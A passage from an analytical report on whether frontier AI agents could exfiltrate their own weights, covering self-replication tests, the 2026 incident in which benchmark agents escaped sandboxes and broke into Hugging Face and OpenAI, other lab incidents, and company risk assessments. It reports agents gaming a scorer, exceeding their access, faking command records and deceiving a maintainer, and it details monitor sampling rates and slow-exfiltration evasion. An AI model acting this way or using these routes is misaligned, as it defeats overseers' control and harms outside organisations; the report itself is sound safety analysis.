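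Palisade's main results instead measure how often an attempt succeeds in its particular setup. Palisade told the model to copy the weights and excluded refusals, which kept the chance of an attempt close to 1.

Multiplying the results of the two kinds of test would be a mistake. Multiplying o1's 2% by Opus 4.6's 81% gives 1.6%, but this doesn't describe any real situation, because the first figure comes from a staged temptation and the second from a different model in a test where nothing guarded the weights. The chance that a model tries can also depend on its chance of success. A model that expects strong defences to catch it may never try, even if it would have copied an unprotected file.

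Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 follows this distinction by listing its self-exfiltration scenarios under "alignment assessment". That section does not show whether the model could get through the company's defences.

### The right goal and the right obstacles

The direct tests require the agent to end up with a working copy of a model on another machine, which is the right goal, but they put little or nothing between the agent and the weights. Agents face stronger obstacles in cyber ranges, where the target is something other than a model's weights.

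Opus 4.6 installed working copies in 81% of Palisade's trials, but it never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts and on average completed only half of the steps. If the weights in Palisade's test had been at the far end of a network like the one in The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 would probably have produced few copies or none.

Later models have finished that range, and they may well be at least as good as Opus 4.6 at copying files and starting servers. One of them could plausibly complete an attack on an undefended network, copy files and start servers in a single run. No test described here has combined these tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, treats cyber-offense and self-replication as separate dimensions of risk.

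Evaluators could combine cyber-offense and self-replication tests by placing a file of weights on a protected machine inside a cyber range and counting a run as a success only if a working copy of the model responds to prompts from outside. They could use an open model's weights instead of a closed model's, padded with meaningless data to the size of a leading model's file. Making the protection realistic would be harder, and the result would depend on whether the limits on outgoing data, the monitoring and the people responding to alarms resembled those of a real developer.

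## Evidence from unrequested intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The systems they attacked were real and had real defenders. Hacking tests usually don't include unrequested attacks or real, defended systems, so this incident and several smaller ones provide evidence that was missing. The published accounts don't describe any theft of weights, but they also don't make clear how close the agents came to reaching any.

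### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the benchmark of real software flaws described earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on July 21, that the models were also less likely to refuse requests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

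The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. On July 8, some agents found a way to misuse that service to get online. They then found login details that other people had exposed online, and used these together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its systems. By July 13 they had run commands on 41 of its production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

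A cyber range run usually tests one agent alone, but these agents shared their work. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had turned the package service into a message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary post with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

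OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's security responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. It rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests two days later, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, 12 days after they had regained internet access.

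### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

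Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and left. One paused over similar doubts, then continued when another agent posted its approval.

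Copying its weights to someone else's computer would not obviously help an agent fool a scorer. These agents therefore probably never tried to steal their weights, so the lack of any reported theft is very weak evidence that they could not have done it.

Whether the attack was fully unrequested is also debatable. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, so they extended a permitted attack to a forbidden target. That is weaker evidence of willingness than a break-in by an agent given a task that didn't involve hacking.

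OpenAI's technical report describes one attempted intrusion by an agent whose task had nothing to do with hacking. On May 8, during a training run, the agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. It tried to reach them by breaking through the package service, but failed. This minor case may be more relevant to weight theft than the famous one, because agents that work near a company's weights will mostly be doing research and programming, and some of their tasks will also be impossible.

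### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself, which is more directly relevant to weight theft. On July 19, some of them escaped their container, took full control of the host machine and moved on to connected machines. In a separate run that day, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that supported the virtual machines used for testing. They obtained credentials for several of OpenAI's internal systems, including the cloud service that stores its secrets. They also created network connections that may have exposed part of the research environment to internet traffic.

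The agents in that separate run used a different model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. They got in with the help of keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. An agent in a cyber range gets no such help, because every run starts from a clean copy of the network.

These agents completed the early stages of a weight theft on a leading developer's own network by learning part of its layout, leaving their sandboxes and taking over other machines. They also controlled systems outside the company, including a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, though running a stolen copy of a leading model would take specialised chips.

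There is much less evidence about the next stage, reaching the machines that hold the weights. OpenAI's account of July 19 lists credentials and control of servers among what the agents gained, but not weights. The company says that the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or availability, but this statement does not cover weights. In its August post, OpenAI says that it quarantined the research model's weights and is tightening access to weights in general, but does not say whether the agents had been able to read any.

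According to the technical report, by July 23 OpenAI had shut down all work that used the research model's family and locked down the weights. It then found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut that down on July 29. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

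This suggests that copies of the weights had been stored with weaker protection than OpenAI now considers appropriate. It is not evidence that the agents found those copies or could open them, since a careful company would take the same steps as a precaution. But the checkpoint found six days late recalls RAND's warning about forgotten copies.

### The dispute over whether weights left

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, commentators argued about whether the agents could have taken their weights with them.

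Those who thought it unlikely that a model had stolen its own weights pointed to the separation between the machines that run an agent's commands and the inference servers that hold the weights. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect the inference servers, because a competitor could use a stolen model. An agent would have to cross much of the company's internal network to reach them, which should set off more alarms than a sandbox escape. On this view, news of a sandbox escape should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely such a theft is.

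Critics mostly agreed that a theft was unlikely, but they thought OpenAI should have to show that it had not happened. They wanted companies to do this after every escape, just as other safety-critical industries have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. OpenAI had taken days to notice what its agents were doing, so its silence about the weights was not very reassuring. Some critics were also concerned that an agent could, without stealing the weights, copy its harness elsewhere and use stolen credentials to keep calling the model on OpenAI's own servers.

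The argument that a theft is unlikely was stronger in July, before the technical report came out. It assumes that the sandboxes and the weights are so well separated that escaping a sandbox is little evidence that an agent could reach the weights. That may still be true of OpenAI's inference servers, but agents that control a research cluster and hold credentials for the company's secrets service are much closer to the weights than agents that have only left a sandbox. The argument about alarms is also weaker than it looked, because an alarm went off in June and the run continued.

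The critics' demand is reasonable, but OpenAI could meet it only with good records, and the agents' own transcripts would not be enough. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. These were small, obvious trials aimed at the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that the investigators did not see agents alter the original records behind the transcripts. However, the investigators' data mostly ended on July 13, six days before agents gained control of the research cluster.

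Records of who opened the stored weights, and of how much data left the company, would be better evidence, provided that the agents could not change them. The size of the weights helps here, but less than it might seem. The agents downloaded one private file of 731 megabytes, and a terabyte of weights is nearly 1,400 times larger. Spread evenly over the 12 days from July 8 to July 20, though, a terabyte would need a connection of only about 8 megabits per second:

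8,000,000 megabits / 1,036,800 seconds ≈ 7.7 megabits per second

A monitoring system that detected only sudden bursts of traffic could miss such a slow transfer. OpenAI now says the protections in its redesigned research environment include detecting exfiltration and unusual data volumes.

The outside investigation could not settle the matter because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. On the available evidence, a theft of weights in July seems unlikely, since the agents had no apparent reason to attempt one and OpenAI has not reported one. But this judgement is based on motive and the usual design of such systems, not on the check of the records that critics were asking for.

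### Cases at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests involving an outside company's environment, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected.

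*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a misconfigured test gave the models their access. The targets were supposed to be fictional, and the three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype) behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. If a model attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of a test, the attack shows ability but is hard to interpret as evidence of willingness.

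The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident, also in July, involved no escape because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, according to Scientific American. Its agents were attempting a simulated challenge. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools, and left behind accounts that later agents could use.

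In the most serious case, Mythos 5 made a sustained and possibly deceptive attempt to get a software project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. Willison quotes the institute's judgement that all the attempts failed and that it is uncertain how far the model understood it was dealing with real people.

Leike's three routes to weight theft included tricking an employee, which hacking tests don't cover. In this case, a model tried to trick a real person without being instructed to. One failed attempt on a software maintainer is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed with an AI company's staff, but it does show that a model under pressure may turn to people when it can't get through the software.

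Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers these cases and others from a second testing organisation, and reports that some attempts across the two sets succeeded.

The rates vary enormously between cases:

| Case | Runs or agents involved in unrequested attacks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | About 700 agents out of tens of thousands | Many impossible tasks; reduced refusals; agents could communicate |
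| Anthropic's review | 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%) | Misconfigured tests |
| AISI, live internet | 10 of 122 runs (8%) | Internet access allowed; faulty instructions in some runs |

The highest rate is roughly 1,900 times the lowest. Differences between models may explain some of that gap, but the conditions varied so much that none of these figures can be used as a general rate of unauthorized attacks by AI agents. They are even less suitable for estimating how often an agent would try to steal its own weights.

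### How much the incidents add to the tests

The Hugging Face incident is strong rule-in evidence for several skills, because one success is enough to show that agents can do something. The agents found unknown flaws, escaped real sandboxes, moved through a leading developer's research network and broke into another company that had its own security team. The incident also removes a common objection to test scores, that a model succeeds only because the test's designer planted a weakness for it to find.

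The incident is much less useful for estimating reliability. It is better counted as one successful attack by a very large group with a great deal of computing power than as 700 successful attacks, because most of the 700 participating agents reused what a few had discovered and shared. A single agent alone might have made no progress, and nobody knows how often similar groups would fail.

The public cases probably overstate how often attempts succeed, because a successful attack is more likely to become public than a failed one. OpenAI mentions a variety of unsuccessful attempts but doesn't give a total. The public cases may also understate how many attempts there are, since Anthropic found its three incidents only when it looked for them. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate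 the worst ones in depth. Such a log would at least show how many attempts companies notice.

The lowered safeguards affect the models' willingness to break into outside systems more than their ability to do so. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions, so the July incident is a poor guide to how the same models behave for ordinary customers.

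Instructions made the models behave better, but this is less reassuring when the concern is weight theft. The instructions did not remove the models' ability to break in. OpenAI also writes that its research workloads often lack the safeguards it uses in its products, and agents doing research inside the company are the ones most likely to work near the weights.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what these agents had done, so success on old records doesn't show that the monitoring would catch a different plan, or an agent that was more careful about what it wrote.

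The agents' long run without being stopped is also hard to interpret. Avoiding detection was the skill leading models still did badly on in Irregular's tests, yet these agents operated inside OpenAI's systems for days. They do not seem to have relied on stealth. Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and their heavy use of the package service had already crashed it once. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) described the agent there as somewhat cautious and more interested in mapping what it could do than in breaking things. The delay in stopping the agents mainly reflects how OpenAI monitored its research environment in July. Closer monitoring might have stopped the same agents within hours, and agents that tried to hide might have lasted longer.

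The agents' targets were test answers, scoring software and the credentials that led to them. The agents did not have to get past the protections that a company puts around its weights, and their largest documented downloads were small compared with a leading model's weights. The incident therefore provides real-world evidence about the early stages of a theft but adds little to what the tests had shown about the later stages.

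### Whether range scores had predicted the break-in

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cyber-range scores had broadly predicted the July incident, which would be a reason to trust them more as a guide to what a model could do on an AI company's network. Epoch notes that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could already take over AISI's simulated company network consistently, and that Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover unknown flaws in widely used software. It concludes that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone, though the details would have been hard to foresee. OpenAI likewise wrote in its first statement that the incident implies that the capabilities measured on AISI's ranges "do apply in real-world settings".

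Epoch published its argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so it is an explanation after the fact rather than a prediction. AISI had been more cautious in April about what its ranges showed for well-defended networks. Still, the ranges measured relevant skills, since the agents in July also had to explore an unfamiliar network, collect credentials and combine several weaknesses.

Results on the cyber ranges did not indicate the scale of the intrusions. A success rate for separate runs, such as 6 out of 10, does not measure what hundreds of agents can do when they share discoveries and some fail their own tasks in order to gather information for the rest.

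Range scores also could not have predicted that the models would attack without being asked, because testers in a range ask for the attack. An earlier AISI observation, described by Epoch, came closer to what happened in July. A model that had accidentally received an impossible challenge tried to get into the system that ran the test, which set off a security alert. Both cases involved an impossible task, a persistent model and an attack on the testers' own infrastructure.

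A developer whose model can finish a cyber range should now assume that a group of its agents could move through an ordinary research network, including the developer's own. Whether they could then reach the weights depends on defences that neither the ranges nor the July incident is known to have tested.

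## Evidence from risk assessments of whole companies

A hacking test gives a model a target and records whether the model gets in. An assessment of a whole company starts with which models the company runs, what its agents have permission to do, how it protects its weights and who checks the agents' work. The same model can pose a larger risk at one company than at another, and a test score cannot reflect that difference.

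METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic have both published risk assessments of whole companies. Their conclusions about the models of early 2026 were fairly reassuring. But the assessments rely heavily on judgement and confidential facts, and later hacking results weakened several of Anthropic's premises.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their confidential facts METR could disclose in the public report.

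METR examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

Hacking results mostly count as evidence of means. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on means included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents did best on work where they could easily check their progress, which METR says includes finding software flaws. On such work, they finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

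Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), explains why strong hacking skills did not lead METR to a more alarming conclusion. An agent looking for a flaw can try many times and quickly learn whether each attempt worked. An agent hiding a deployment for weeks has to understand what is monitoring it, keep its access and leave consistent records, and one mistake can expose it. Irregular found a similar gap between exploiting flaws and evading detection in its tests.

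METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Wanting to finish a task is a more plausible motive for a rogue deployment than for weight theft. An agent that runs out of computing power might finish its task by starting extra copies inside the company, but a copy on someone else's server would rarely help.

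On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. To do hard tasks, the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language, which a monitor can read. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

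METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

### From rogue deployments to weight theft

METR's executive summary contains no conclusion about weight theft, and the finding about rogue deployments does not directly apply to it. An agent mainly needs computing power to start a small rogue deployment, and 80,000 Hours reports that agents could obtain roughly as much as the employee they worked for. At some companies, weights are harder to access than computing power. Wiblin says that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to weights and that Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. He knew of no such protection at Meta.

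A two-person rule prevents an agent with one employee's permissions from getting the file just by requesting it. It gives less protection if the agent can persuade a second employee, break the software that enforces the rule, or find a forgotten copy that the rule doesn't cover.

The reassuring half of METR's finding is also less reassuring about theft, because a rogue deployment has to last to achieve much, while an agent stealing weights only has to stay hidden until the transfer finishes. At 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer. So an agent that the company would catch within a few days could still take the weights if the limit on outgoing data were loose enough.

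METR says the terms of the pilot limited its report. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, which removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements.

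These terms make METR's finding that agents could start a rogue deployment more credible than its finding that they could not do much more. No company benefits from having this said publicly about its agents, so METR presumably had good evidence for it. But a company whose agents could do much more would have had the strongest reason to withdraw from the assessment.

### Anthropic's argument on self-exfiltration

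Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers the company's activities as a whole, applies an updated version of the argument to Claude Opus 4.6. Both list pathways by which a model's own actions could contribute to a catastrophe, and give each factor that makes a pathway less likely a grade of strong, moderate or weak. Self-exfiltration is Pathway 6 in the pilot and Pathway 5 in the 2026 report.

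| Premise | What it rests on | Opus 4 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt the theft | Alignment | Moderate | Moderate |
| The company would probably notice an attempt | Limited capability, and monitoring | Strong | Moderate |
| Protections around the weights would stop it | Security | Moderate | Weak |
| A stolen copy would struggle to keep itself running | Limited capability | Moderate | Weak |
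| A successful theft would do limited harm | Judgement about consequences | Moderate | Moderate |

The alignment premise comes from tests of what the model tends to do. Opus 4 attempted to exfiltrate itself only in unusual situations where, over many turns, the test had led it to believe that this was the ethical choice. It did not try to escape on its own initiative, even in staged settings where escape looked easy. But when testers put it in the position of a model that had already escaped, it was very likely to keep pursuing the goals in its prompt and unlikely to report what had happened. Anthropic also classes self-exfiltration as a low-frequency pathway, meaning that a few harmful actions could be enough. Evidence that misbehaviour is rare is therefore less reassuring for this pathway than for one that requires hundreds of harmful actions.

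To support the detection premise, Anthropic argues that a model would very likely have to write out its plan in its reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it would succeed. Anthropic also thought it more likely than not that its monitoring would notice a failed attempt.

In February 2026, an automatic monitor checked at least 10% of prompts from most employees who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a theft involved 10 suspicious prompts and the monitor sampled each one independently at a 10% rate, it would have about a 65% chance of checking at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). With 30 suspicious prompts, the chance would be about 96%. To stop the theft, the monitor would also have to flag the prompt as suspicious, and someone would have to respond before the weights left the company. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitors did not cover every internal use of its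 models and that it had not tested them from end to end.

To support the security premise, the pilot cites strict limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve certain actions. Anthropic considered these fairly strong protection against agents that were less capable than human experts or knew little about its systems. It had no direct evaluations of weight theft, but thought it unlikely, "though not impossible", that an Opus 4 agent with a typical technical employee's permissions could take the weights without being stopped. About four months after publishing this judgement, Anthropic rated weight security as only a weak factor for Opus 4.6. Its discussion of the pathway doesn't explain the change. The protections may have stayed the same while the model improved.

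The fourth premise is that an escaped copy would have to pay for computing power or steal it. An experiment Wiblin describes suggests that paying would be difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it earned nothing in four runs. But an agent that can hack may not need money, since Palisade's agents installed their copies on machines they had broken into.

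Anthropic's final premise is that even a successful theft would probably do less damage than most of the other pathways could. Anthropic adds that catching a model in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful theft would increase it, because the company would learn of the problem and respond. That argument is reasonable for attempts the company detects, but the company would learn nothing from a theft it missed. The February report also warns that criminals might find it easier to steal weights from an outside server, even if the model never managed to operate there, a danger that the pilot's account of this pathway does not mention.

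Three of the five ratings fell from one report to the next and none rose, but Anthropic's overall verdict on sabotage risk remained "very low but not negligible". These results may be consistent, because the verdict covers several pathways and Anthropic does not calculate it from the ratings. Readers therefore cannot work out how much weaker a premise would have to become to change the verdict.

### The premises that cyber results weakened

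Cyber tests played a small part in the original argument. The pilot's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex work relied mainly on autonomy tests and secondarily on cyber tests. But the 2026 cyber results are relevant to several of the argument's premises, including some that Anthropic did not base on cyber tests.

The claim that a model would usually fail visibly is less secure than it was in February. Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's range The Last Ones, whereas the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. If the company stops the agent after half of its failed attempts, as in the earlier calculation, raising the success rate per attempt from 10% to 60% raises the chance of eventual success from about 18% to 75%:

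0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

The Last Ones had no defenders, so 60% is far too high an estimate for weight theft. But the calculation shows how much the detection premise depends on models being unreliable.

The other half of the detection premise is that a model would write out its plan. This holds up better, because skill at exploiting flaws doesn't help a model reason without writing anything down. But a readable plan is useful only if a company reads it in time. In July, OpenAI's agents openly discussed their attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI still took days to connect the attack to them.

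In 2025, Anthropic could support the security premise partly by assuming that its agents had less than expert ability. After GPT-6 Astra's exploits against a browser and an operating-system kernel, a developer can no longer assume this about exploiting flaws. But none of the published hacking tests described here shows a model getting terabytes past a limit on outgoing data or defeating a two-person rule. The cyber results therefore give developers a reason to test these protections, but do not show that the protections would fail.

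The claim of limited harm has also become harder to defend. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should treat the model as a possible loss-of-control risk as well as a tool for misuse. They note that Anthropic considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws serious enough to limit access to selected defenders. If the model is too dangerous for general release, a copy running without safeguards would be dangerous too. Anthropic could reply that its premise is about catastrophic or irreversible harm relative to other pathways, and that a wave of break-ins would not necessarily be catastrophic. That reply becomes less convincing as models get better at hacking.

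Test scores have little bearing on the alignment premise because the testers ask for the attacks. The 2026 intrusions are more relevant. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned release so far but could sometimes take concerning actions. Four months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These probably include the three breaches during hacking tests that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions.

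The pilot had listed in advance examples of events that would call its argument into doubt. One was a model passing an alignment audit and then attempting something flagrantly misaligned that nobody had foreseen and that could make one of the pathways much more likely. Whether the breaches qualify is debatable, because the models may have mistaken their real targets for fictional ones. Even so, the breaches gave Anthropic a better reason to revise its view of alignment than any cyber range score would have.

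### Cyber ability and autonomy in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company watches for and how it responds. Its treatment of autonomy has changed repeatedly. The first version, from 2023, made early signs of autonomous self-replication one of the triggers for ASL-3 protections. The second, from 2024, replaced that trigger with a checkpoint that called for further evaluation. It also set formal thresholds for the ability to automate AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate, without a formal threshold.

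In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that the policy had so far come into force mainly because of the risk that people would misuse its models. Its commitments on misalignment applied to future models that passed a threshold no model had yet reached. The pilot report was practice for when a model did. Opus 4 had not crossed the ASL-4 threshold for AI research, so the policy did not depend on the report's conclusions. By February 2026, Anthropic was less sure that its models were below the threshold. It did not believe that Opus 4.6 required ASL-4 safeguards for autonomy, but described the model as being in a "gray zone" where it could not cleanly rule out the need for them.

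Anthropic issued its February report under version 3 of the policy, which covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: two involving chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research and development. The policy has no separate category for cyber-offense. Autonomy matters for both sabotage and automated research.

According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes, the threat model corresponding to the sabotage category applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Mythos Preview fits this description, as did some earlier models. The criterion does not specify a test score, so applying it requires judgement.

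This criterion is useful for assessing weight theft because it includes access, which no hacking test measures. However, a model already in the category can become much better at hacking without reaching another threshold, whereas OpenAI has formal capability levels for cybersecurity. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so a company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to check the decision against.

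### Confidential evidence and short-lived conclusions

Assessments of whole companies cover the agents, permissions and defences that would matter in a real theft, but the public can check very little of the evidence. A company cannot publish every detail of how it guards its weights, and Anthropic redacted parts of both its reports.

Outside review makes up for some of this. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found that it mostly presented the evidence clearly. METR also reviewed the 2025 pilot. Reviewers can find gaps in an argument by reading the full text, but this is a weaker check than having an agent try to get the weights past the company's real defences.

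The ratings are hard to interpret even for someone with full access. According to the pilot, Anthropic did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. The company later changed its rating from "very low" to "low", which may have meant a small change or a large one. A change in the overall rating also does not show how much more likely Anthropic considers a theft of weights in particular.

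These assessments also go out of date quickly. The pilot relied mainly on evidence up to August 20, 2025. By the time Anthropic finished it in late October, the company had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the pilot's conclusions do not cover. METR published its findings in May 2026, about two months after its assessment period ended. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

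The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's risk report, published on August 14, 2026, covers the period up to July 15. OpenAI's agents took control of a research cluster on July 19, four days after that period ended. The report also disclosed lapses at Anthropic itself. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, in one case unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Such a lapse removes the monitoring that the detection premise depends on, and an assessment based on the company's usual safeguards would not account for it.

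Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. In its pilot report, Anthropic says that a gain in reasoning ability equal to three months of progress at the pace of early 2025 could call into question an alignment audit like the one for Opus 4. An assessment could therefore go out of date before Anthropic publishes the next one.

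## How threshold rules combine cyber and autonomy results

Anthropic has no formal threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI has one, and a model's cybersecurity level determines which safeguards the company must put in place. But to steal its own weights, a model would need both hacking skill and the ability to pursue that goal without direction, and OpenAI assesses that kind of autonomy separately. How the rules combine the two results can determine whether a high hacking score leads to any protection against the model itself. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed publicly about what the rules required.

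### Weight theft as a threshold in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a threshold for weight theft itself. OpenAI planned to grade models from Low to Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological), persuasion, and model autonomy. A model would be Critical in autonomy if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", survive and replicate profitably outside the company with minimal instruction, or do AI research entirely on its own.

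Unlike a threshold for a skill, one that refers to "current prevailing security" depends on the company's defences as well as the model. A model could cross the threshold without improving if those defences weakened, and better defences could bring it back below. Applying this threshold properly would require a test against the company's actual servers, of the kind Leike had asked for three months earlier.

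The document included a mock scorecard to show what the evidence might look like. One entry, a "weights escape" test, measured whether the model could get through any important layer of defence around its own weights, for instance by finding a flaw in the software that runs it. Another entry, under persuasion, recorded whether the model could convince any employee to try to copy the weights to a new location. The imaginary model failed both tests. Real models have since become much better at the first task. Judging by its results on Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Astra might well get through one layer, though that would still leave it far from stealing the weights.

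OpenAI's commitments took effect when any single category reached a given level. The company said that abilities don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so it was safer not to wait for several to rise together. It also acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact and that it had grouped the risks partly for operational convenience.

### Autonomy without a threshold in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) distinguishes Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, from Research Categories, which cover abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet consider ready for thresholds. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

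OpenAI kept cybersecurity as a Tracked Category but split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became Research Categories because OpenAI did not consider its accounts of how those two abilities could cause severe harm mature enough.

The cyber thresholds have two levels:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
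|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Meet the High standard for security; protect against misuse before external release; protect against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment; support cyberdefence |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

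A model can reach Critical sooner under this version because the 2023 definition required exploits across all software projects, while the new one requires them in "many" critical systems.

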